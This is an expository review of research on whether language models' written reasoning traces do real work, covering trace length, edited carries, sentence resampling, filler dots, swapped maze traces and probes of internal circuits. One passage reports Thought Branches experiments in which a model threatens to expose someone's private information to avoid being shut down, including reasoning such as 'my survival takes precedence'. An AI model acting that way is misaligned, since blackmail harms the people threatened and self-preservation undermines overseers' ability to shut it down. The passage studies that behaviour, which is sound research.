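With the standard method, doubling the length of the string takes about eight times as much work. The models' token use rose at first, peaked at roughly a tenth of the limit and then fell. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense, but its written steps are visible and give some idea of why. The researchers had GPT-5 classify those steps. By its classification, short strings mostly led to attempts to apply the grammar, and longer ones to guesses based on how the string looked. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". One response was right to reject a string, but the reason it gave was that the string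 lacked a certain word, which wasn't in the grammar.

OpenAI hides the traces of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers infer the same shift from token counts. A falling count doesn't prove the shift, because some bad strings can be ruled out in a few steps. But the models score near chance on the longer strings, which they would not do if they had found good shortcuts, so the inference is probably right for those strings.

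A model can thus follow a new grammar when the problem is small but guess from appearances when it is large. The constraint account fits the first behaviour and the prediction account fits the second, so it may be a mistake to ask which account is true of a model without specifying the size of the problem.

Failure on a long problem can also come from misreading it. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared models that reasoned in writing with models that only translated the problem into formal logic for an outside solver. On standard tests of up to about five steps, the strongest models did almost equally well both ways. On problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, reasoning in writing kept 62.2% of its accuracy, while using the solver kept 76.7%.

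The solver makes no logical errors, so faulty translation must explain most of the roughly one-quarter loss in accuracy when models used it. With written reasoning, the loss was more than a third. If misreading lowers accuracy about equally in both approaches, it accounts for over half of the loss in written reasoning, and errors in following the rules account for the rest. This split is rough because a model may misread problems differently when it translates them. Wang and colleagues also discarded generated problems on which a language model disagreed with the solver, which probably removed some of the hardest ones for written reasoning.

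### Have newer models fixed this?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers trained now-obsolete models. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no figures, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. He may well be right about the puzzles in Apple's paper. GPT-5's results on logic puzzles don't contradict him, because GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.5.

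*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles with explicit rules and also found that success dropped sharply past a certain puzzle size, which varied by task. Just below that size, models often stated a rule correctly and then broke it, or lost track of the current position. The paper describes the models' reasoning as becoming unreliable and warns against concluding that they "stop reasoning".

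Some models newer than those from 2025 also write shorter traces on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner. Kimi K2.6 was an exception, using slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest across all its attempts. None of these is an OpenAI model, so these results don't test Bubeck's claim.

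Kambhampati calls the limit that Apple found the "inference horizon", beyond which a model can't follow steps reliably. He told Quanta Magazine that newer models extend the horizon unevenly, and that most of the time they probably don't learn the underlying procedure. A longer horizon doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because either a lower error rate per step or more training examples would extend it. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers behind RELIC, thinks the label matters less than whether a system can "apply an algorithm reliably".

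### Success on research problems

Research problems are a stricter test than puzzles of whether a model can solve something new. Nobody had solved the unit distance problem before May 2026, so OpenAI's model could not have recalled a complete solution. Quanta Magazine also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI on 67 mathematical problems, and that it rediscovered known solutions or improved on them. The rediscoveries are weaker evidence, because the known solutions may have been in the training data.

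A correct proof also satisfies constraints on content, since each line has to follow from earlier lines and known results. A defender of the prediction account can still say the model combined familiar kinds of steps in a new order, but that concedes most of what the two accounts disagree about, as the same reply did for Liang and colleagues' chains of string operations.

A proof checker can also let a system succeed when most of its model's attempts break the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, according to Quanta Magazine, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. If a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of writing at least one in 3,000 attempts, and a checker can pick it out. But the model must still keep to the rules fairly well at each step. If a proof has 100 steps and the model has a one-half chance of getting each right, it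 will write a valid proof only about once in 10^30 attempts.

Bubeck indicated that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem without Lean. That makes the proof better evidence about the model itself, but outsiders can still learn little about the trace. OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can check whether the summary's argument is valid, but not whether the original trace contained the same argument, how many false starts it had, or whether later lines used earlier ones. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep raw traces private. It also reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found reasoning models solving visual puzzles through "surface-level" shortcuts, so a right answer to a new problem may not come from the rule the test was meant to measure.

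### Trace length in people and models

If a trace stores intermediate results, problems that need more of them should have longer traces. Human response times provide an independent measure of difficulty, because people take longer over harder problems. De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared these times with the length of R1's traces on seven kinds of task. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation between the two averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind, so trace length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in human times. Across kinds of task, the correlation was 0.97.

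Critics replied that longer traces might just be a stylistic habit. Vankov and colleagues (2026) pointed to long traces for "2 + 2" and found that a model's effort setting, which is supposed to control how much it reasons, hardly changed its accuracy on most tasks. Hu and Wang then tested two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six kinds of task at low, medium and high effort. The correlation between kinds of task was about 0.89 at every setting.

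That stability is less impressive than it sounds, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average length was nearly the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training largely fixes how many tokens a model uses on each problem. Their statistical tests for an effect of effort were inconclusive. The figure of 0.89 also rests on only six points. The slowest task for both people and models was judging causes in short stories, perhaps because stories take longer to read and restate.

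Hu and Wang's arithmetic problems are a better test, because problems of similar length can differ in difficulty. The harder version had the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons, such as subtraction against addition, or sums with a carry against sums without one. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model's traces showed the same pattern.

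Both accounts can explain this, because a sum with a carry has an extra result to store and its written solution has an extra line to copy. Earlier work cited by Hu and Wang gives a hint about which matters more. In that work, smaller models learned to copy the traces of models trained with reward. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. So copying the form of the traces didn't fully reproduce how their length depends on the problem.

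People could solve all of these tasks in a single sitting. On the largest grammars and the hardest mathematics problems, many models' traces got shorter as difficulty rose, so a short trace can mean either that the problem was easy or that the model stopped before solving it.

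## Does the answer depend on what the written steps say?

A trace can be long because the answer depends on every step, or because the model keeps writing after it has reached the answer. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers change the steps and check whether the answer changes.

Researchers can alter the written steps either in a trained model's trace or in the traces that a network learns from. The first method tests whether that model uses what its trace says, while the second tests whether a network can learn to do without meaningful steps. One model may depend on its steps even though another, trained differently, does equally well with meaningless ones.

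### Changing a carry

The clearest evidence that the steps matter comes from arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on long multiplication and on a puzzle that asks for the largest total a path can collect by moving only right or down through a grid of numbers. The model almost always multiplied correctly when it wrote out the steps, but without them it struggled with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

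The researchers then changed one number in the finished model's trace and let the model continue. For 8493 × 7, the usual method starts with 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a 1 and a carry of 2. Next, 9 × 7 + 2 = 65 gives a 5 and a carry of 6, and the final product is 59,451. The researchers replaced the carry of 2 with a 4. Since 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, only the tens digit of the product should change, from 5 to 7, and the model did write 59,471.

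That is the wrong product for 8493 × 7. A model that recalled the answer or recomputed it from the question would have written 59,451, so this one almost certainly read and used the carry.

Changing a written value had the expected effect less often in multiplication than in the grid puzzle, and shortcuts were the most common reason. One problem included 7967 × 1000 as a substep, and the researchers changed a carry in it from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model's result for the substep stayed the same. Multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged, so the model could copy 7967 without using the digits it had just written, though carries can matter in other substeps.

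The researchers also trained a model on traces that kept only numbers and symbols, without words such as "carry". It did about as well as one trained on the full traces, and sometimes better. In another version, the model stored each intermediate number as a single vector (a list of numbers inside the network) instead of as written digits. This hardly affected multiplication, though accuracy on some grids fell by 9%. When one vector had to cover two neighbouring grid cells, accuracy on larger numbers dropped almost to zero, because each step took up to three times as much calculation. The model needed intermediate values close enough together to compute each from the last in one pass, but it didn't need the words around them.

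These traces contained little besides values. A reasoning model's trace also contains plans, doubts and repetition, and if someone changes a plan, nobody can say in advance what number should result.

### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test such sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

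To measure the effect of a sentence S, they cut the trace just before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. They also did this with the cut just after S. From the first set they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning, and then compared the final answers:

importance of S = KL(answers without S, answers with S).

This is zero if the answers are the same in both sets. The comparison isolates the effect of S fairly well, because the text before S is identical in both sets and only the text carries over from one pass to the next.

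One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model at first works towards 20. In sentence 13 it turns to converting the number to decimal instead, and many more continuations from that point end in the right answer. In the original trace, the model then gets 419,430 in decimal and 19 binary digits, notes the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic and explains the mistake.

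An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, would have missed the importance of sentence 13. That sentence only begins a calculation, so it has little effect on an immediate answer. In general, forced answers make calculations look most important, whereas resampling gives more weight to plans and to sentences that reverse an earlier step. If a calculation follows from a plan, the model will usually carry it out even after the sentence that contains it is removed.

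A defender of the prediction account can accept all of this. Perhaps "convert it to decimal" is a cue that makes a familiar routine more probable, much like Kambhampati's prompt augmentation. Resampling shows that the content of a sentence affects the answer, but not whether the sentence acts as a cue or stores a result.

Another of Bogdan and colleagues' tests comes closer to doing so. They prevented the network from attending to one sentence and measured how much its predictions for each later sentence changed. Hiding the sentence that gives 419,430 markedly changed the predictions for two much later sentences, one where the model turns to verifying that number and one where it confirms it. We would expect this if the network looks the number up. However, hiding a sentence puts the network in a situation that never occurs in training, and the results correlated only weakly with those from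 resampling (0.20 on average, though the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces).

Resampling also casts doubt on experiments that use handwritten changes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which a model can threaten to expose someone's private information, for example to avoid being shut down. Adding handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern to the traces hardly changed how often the model made the threat. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the threats.

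In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines about as often as the model's own sentences did (65% of the time, against 67%). So the model seems to have followed many of the handwritten sentences at first and dropped them later. If an edit doesn't change the final answer, that doesn't show that the model ignored the edit. The model may have considered and rejected it, which the constraint account also allows.

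Models can also repeat an idea after someone removes it, so Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. Statements such as "my survival takes precedence" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect.

### Steps that barely move the answer

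Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied small random changes to the numbers in each step of finished traces, then forced the model to answer right after that step. They recorded the probability of the model's original answer and calculated two differences:

necessity = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered), with all earlier steps intact;

sufficiency = the same difference, with all earlier steps altered too.

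A step's score is the average size of two changes in the answer's probability, both caused by altering that step. One is measured with the earlier steps intact and the other with them not intact. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the changes are 0.02 and 0.20, and the score is 0.11. The second change matters because a trace often contains the same result twice, and then neither copy is necessary while the other is intact.

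The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, but the check had no effect and the model gave an answer based on the altered numbers.

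The percentages probably overstate how much of a trace is useless, because the score relies on answers the model is forced to give partway through. The sentence that starts the decimal conversion of 66666 would probably score close to zero. The first carry in 8493 × 7 might too, even though it determines one of the digits in the final answer, because a model forced to answer at that point will probably get the product wrong whether the carry is 2 or 4. Later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation.

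Experiments that edit a completed trace can also understate how much its steps mattered. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on school word problems. When the models had to answer after their first step, they were right on under 5% of the problems they eventually solved, and accuracy rose as the steps accumulated. But when the same models were given a completed solution, they tended to copy its stated answer instead of retracing the steps. If an experimenter corrupts an early step and leaves the last line alone, the answer may therefore survive only because the model copies it, even though the steps were essential when the model first wrote them.

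This weakens one of Zhao, Sun and colleagues' further tests. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest. It did nearly as well as before, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy. The model may have done well because one of the remaining steps stated the answer.

Their training experiment avoids that problem. They trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own shortened traces and then had it solve new problems from scratch. Its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488 on average, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two-thirds of 732, so the reduction was one-third.) The model had no finished solution to copy from, so it evidently didn't need about a third of its usual text on these problems. Some of that text may still have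 been useful, since a check can be worth making even when it finds no errors and leaves the answer unchanged.

### When is the answer fixed?

If a model has its answer before it writes the first step, the steps can't have produced that answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) investigated when the answer appears inside the network. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from a network's internal activity at a given layer and position.

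Before the trace began, the best probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. All values were single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. During the trace, probes read both values almost perfectly. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. When a problem included a variable that didn't affect the answer, the probes never read its value reliably, so the model may not have computed it.

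Probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also transplanted internal activity from one problem to another. After the model had written its trace, changing the activity at the positions of the trace could change the answer, but changing it at the positions of the question could not. The last steps mattered most. This is strong evidence that the models worked out these answers while writing the trace. However, the prompt contained three worked examples that prescribed the steps, and none of the nine models was a reasoning model that writes thousands of words.

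On other tasks the answer appears much earlier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what could be inferred from two models' internal states with what could be inferred from their traces so far. On easy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, probes could identify the final answer from the start of the trace, well before it could be inferred from the text. On harder questions, the answer became identifiable from the internal states and the text at more similar rates. This difference fits the constraint account, because a model can often recall a fact in a single pass but not carry out a long derivation.

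The answer can also settle partway through the trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically went from changeable guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, and the steps they wrote afterward had no further effect on it. Stopping the trace at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's repetitive trace for the robe problem seems to be an example.

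A model may decide what to do before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether models would call an external tool, such as a search program. In some cases a probe of the model's internal activity could predict the decision before the model had written one token of its trace. Pushing that activity towards the opposite decision flipped the outcome in between 7% and 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its trace. But whether to use a tool is a choice between two options, which may well take only one pass through the model, so we can infer little from this result about problems that need many steps.

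An early reading from a probe is also easy to misinterpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a probe placed just before the model mentions a possible answer may detect the upcoming words, whether or not they turn out to be the final answer. This was a serious problem on two of the paper's benchmarks but not on MMLU. Even on MMLU, a clear reading didn't establish when the model had committed to the answer. A model may lean towards one option at the start and still choose another if a later step counts against the first.

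### Dots in place of steps

A more drastic test replaces the reasoning steps with *filler tokens*, which are meaningless tokens such as dots. These did not help in Wei and colleagues' experiment or in later tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a network can learn to use dots. Their task was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit place. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A network can add one pair of items at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum. It can add all the pairs at the same time because no dot depends on another's result.

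The network was tiny, with 34 million parameters and four layers, and it learned this one task from 10 million examples. On lists of 12 items, it got 66% right without dots, close to what guessing would get, and 100% with them. Using fewer dots lowered its accuracy, so the network was doing useful computation at those positions.

But the dots helped only with the right training. Half of the examples used dots, and the other half included the written-out sums of pairs, which showed the network a method it could carry out in parallel. On longer lists, a network trained only on dots did no better than one without dots. Training also failed when the written examples were more like ordinary reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier results. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

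Larger models now do so without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Some questions required a fact and a sum, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Others were chains of equations, such as: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (The answer is 164, because da is 81.)

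| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 35% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Counting up from 1 worked about as well as dots. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the network had not yet seen the question. Kimi K2.5, which has been trained to reason at length, also improved on the equations, from 31% to 46%, when the researchers switched off its normal trace and gave it filler instead.

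Brauer and colleagues could often recover the hidden intermediate values from the model's internal activity at the filler positions. They converted the activity at each position into the vocabulary tokens it most resembled, then had another language model pick the likely intermediate values from the top 50. The best language model for this step recovered between 82% and 94% of them. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first appeared early in the dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was not.

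To test whether the model used these values, the researchers copied its cached internal results at the dots from one question to another. With 100 dots, the model switched to the first question's answer 13% of the time on questions that required adding a number to a fact, and 6% of the time on the equations. That answer also generally became far more probable, typically rising from about the 96th most probable to the 11th on the fact questions. The dots therefore influenced the answer, even though the model could still read the original question directly.

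Dots and written steps seem to work differently. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once, but across more positions. This fits the theory of transformers, because dots add room for parallel computation but no extra depth. Pfau and colleagues point out that even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within TC0.

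### Search traces from the wrong maze

Steps can also look meaningful but be irrelevant to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) from Kambhampati's group trained networks with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores whichever open square seems to lie on the shortest route. Each step records a square, the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left, so a program can check it.

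The researchers then shuffled the traces between mazes. In this "swapped" training set, each maze had its own correct path but the search trace of a different maze. They trained each network on 500,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on new mazes of the same type and on caves generated by a random walk.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Same type of maze | Random-walk caves |
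| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branching, without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching, without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching, without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they did better than those trained on correct traces in every row of this comparison. A follow-up with Qwen3, an existing 8-billion-parameter model, gave broadly similar results.

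These networks had learned to write traces unrelated to the maze, so the traces contained almost no information about it. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between two explanations for the networks' success. The trace may have served as filler that gave the network more computation to work out the path. Or learning to produce search traces may have taught the network something useful about mazes in general, even if it didn't need the trace to solve a new one.

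Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found a clear case of the second kind in small models that pass vectors from step to step instead of writing words. On two sets of logic problems, the models gave almost the same answers without these steps. When the researchers trained models that could answer either with or without the steps, the advantage of using them nearly vanished, so it must have come mostly from the training. On arithmetic the steps did matter, and the researchers could decode the expected calculation from them in 65% to 93% of correct answers. However, those models had learned from correct traces, so the comparison with swapped traces is only suggestive.

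Another result from the maze study may help explain why meaningless traces do no harm. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces grew. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than meaning. A network can learn to use traces that are always relevant or to ignore traces that never are, but when the two are mixed it has no reliable way to separate them.

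These results don't show that the networks trained on correct traces ignored the traces they wrote. Testing that would require changing a line in one of those traces and letting the network continue. On mazes with randomly placed walls, only 81% of these networks' correct paths came with a fully valid trace. This standard is strict, because one illegal step in a trace of thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid.

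Reinforcement learning then raised that network's accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell to 43%. Multiplying accuracy by that share shows that the path and trace were both right on 46% of mazes before this training and 39% afterwards. The whole gain therefore came from correct paths with invalid traces. But on the branching mazes, the share with both right rose from about 78% to 88%. Rewarding only answers can make traces better or worse, depending on which changes in the network happen to improve accuracy.

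Kambhampati and colleagues cite findings like these to argue against reading traces as explanations. They explicitly exclude research on how the tokens help the model itself, and give the work on resampling as an example. So their position is compatible with a model whose later steps depend heavily on its earlier ones.

### When the words have to carry the result

Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning *tokens*, which the network processes, from reasoning *text*, which is the same tokens as an English speaker understands them. The experiments suggest that tokens can help in two ways. A token can hold a value, as the carry did in 8493 × 7, and then changing the token changes the result. Or it can provide a position where the network does some of its computation, as the dots did for Mozart's age, and then almost any token works.

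Which of these happens depends partly on the problem. If the network can do the necessary work in parallel, filler may be enough. On a long serial problem such as the one with the cups, the network has to write results down. A network trained on swapped traces would learn to write orders unrelated to the cups in question, which would help it no more than dots. It should therefore fail on long enough lists (again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ). The maze results don't contradict this, because all the mazes were the same limited size, and the network also wrote out the path move by move, so each move could serve as a step towards the next.

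Training also affects whether the answer depends on the written steps. The models in Kudo and colleagues' study worked out two-step sums in writing, as the examples in their prompt did. Larger models can do many such sums without writing out the steps. The maze networks trained on swapped traces could learn to ignore what they wrote, because it didn't help them find the answer. A shortcut can also lead a model to ignore a single written step, as when the multiplication model copied 7967.

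The most extreme results on both sides come from small networks with narrow training. The network that did as well with dots as with written steps had 34 million parameters, most of the maze results come from networks with 380 million, and the model that treated carries as variables had 1.5 billion. Each had learned one or two tasks in a fixed format. The evidence from large general models is more mixed. Dots help DeepSeek V3, but it still gets 39% of the equation chains wrong with them, and in a single trace from Kimi-K2.6, some steps strongly affect the answer and others hardly affect it.

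## Does the network handle symbols and rules internally?

When researchers changed a written carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model changed one digit of its answer from 5 to 7. It used the carry, but it could have done so by calculating 9 × 7 + 4 or by matching the line to similar lines in its training data. Both processes would produce the same text, so researchers have to look at what the network does between tokens to tell them apart.

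### How researchers look inside a network

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Later layers compute from these activations. Kudo and colleagues used *probes* to read values from them. A researcher could likewise train a probe on thousands of dinner puzzles to recover whether Ann comes. If the probe works on new puzzles, the activations contain Ann's status, but the network may never use it.

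*Activation patching*, which Kudo and colleagues also used, tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, one with "Ann comes" and one with "Ann stays away", and copies the activations at one layer and token from the second run into the first. If the network then continues as though Ann were absent, those activations encoded whether she was coming, and later layers used that information. *Ablation* is a cruder test in which the researcher replaces some activations with zeros or an average and checks what the network can no longer do.

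*Circuit tracing* tries to map the chain of causes behind a single answer. Unlike probing and patching, it doesn't require researchers to start with some idea of what they are looking for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually has many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, and drew the strongest links as a graph.

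For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing the same features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step, although the researchers found that it also used a shortcut.

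### Roles and tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had models complete patterns of random tokens. One prompt gave two examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the incomplete "ks ixe". The right continuation is "ks", because the third token in each example repeats the first. The researchers call this pattern ABA. They also tested ABB, in which the third token repeats the second. Because the tokens are random, a model can't rely on having often seen them together. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% right after two examples.

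A programmer would solve this with variables, by working out that the third item equals the first and then looking up the first item. Yang and colleagues argue that the network does much the same in three stages, each using different *attention heads*, which are units that copy information between tokens. This model has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens in each example and record their roles, such as "repeats the first". In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" fetch the token that has this role in the current example.

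The main test used pairs of prompts with the same answer. With ordinary words in place of random tokens, a pair could look like this:

| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat dog cat, sun cup sun, pen hat | ABA | pen |
| dog cat cat, cup sun sun, hat pen | ABB | pen |

Patching replaces a head's activations in the first run with the same head's activations from the second. If the head carries the token "pen", the answer will stay the same. If it carries the role "repeats the second", the answer should change to "hat", which neither prompt would produce by itself. Patching a small set of heads in the early and middle layers did push the output towards "hat". A companion test, which kept the pattern the same but swapped the last two tokens, identified the retrieval heads.

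The network also needed these heads. As the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

Ordinary *induction heads* find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A network that only matched text might be expected to rely on them, but they don't work here because the examples have no tokens in common except separators. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between how much a head behaved like an ordinary induction head and how much it mattered as a symbolic head.

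They tested 13 models from four families. All the models that did well had the three types of head in the same order. The old GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words, such as pairs of opposites. In the word analogies, though, different relations often relied on different heads. The network seems to go through similar stages each time but use partly different components.

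Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced these stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. The mechanism was working before the models became accurate. Patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. A prompt with no examples contains no information about the rule, so the patched activations must have supplied it.

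The last stage works only if the network tracks which token has which role. For this, Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models add a kind of shared tag to the activations for a thing and its attribute. In the dinner puzzle, "Ann" and "away" would share one tag, and "Ben" and "comes" would share another.

### True and false

The dinner puzzle also needs "or", "not" and "if". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied problems such as "A is true, B is false, C = (not A or not B), what is C?" The answer is true. The problems took one or two steps and used 11 rules of logic, including De Morgan's laws (by which "not both" means the same as "not one or not the other"). The models tested were Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and small versions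 of Llama and Mistral. The models had to answer immediately, so there was no trace.

Each problem had a twin in which one changed fact reversed the answer. In the example above, C is false if B is true. The researchers analysed only pairs in which a model answered both problems correctly. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models did this for about 75% of pairs, compared with 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so many of Llama's and Mistral's successes could be luck.

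Chen and colleagues replaced the activations for each part of a problem with an average, layer by layer, to find out where in the network that part mattered. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. All four models showed this order, even when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so the order doesn't simply follow the text.

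Patching then showed that, in early layers, the information was concentrated at the word "true" or "false" that ends each fact. In the middle layers, some of it moved from these words to mentions of the variables, as it would if the network were looking up the value of A to use it. The shift was clearest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral. On harder rules, the words "true" and "false" kept more of their influence into the late layers.

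The researchers identified "fact-retrieval heads" that attend back to these words. When they ablated 64 of them in Qwen3-14B, the right answer's lead in probability over the wrong one fell by an average of 0.74. Ablating 64 heads with no identified role raised it by only 0.04. The other model families gave less clear results. Llama started at only about 60% accuracy and fell to about 55% whichever role the researchers targeted, while Mistral did much worse even when they ablated heads with no identified role.

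On the constraint account, a network reads a stored value and applies a rule to it. The study is good evidence, at least in Qwen3, that the network reads the value, but it gives much less evidence about the rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what happens in the parts of each layer that combine information at a single token, which is probably where the network computes "not A or not B". It could have a general way of handling "not" and "or", or it could have memorised the results for common expressions. Two variables have only four combinations of true and false, so memorising the results wouldn't be hard. Hong and colleagues earlier found heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 that locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and select the answer, but only for simple chains of "if" statements.

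### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. This suggests that Haiku, though it writes one token at a time, did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

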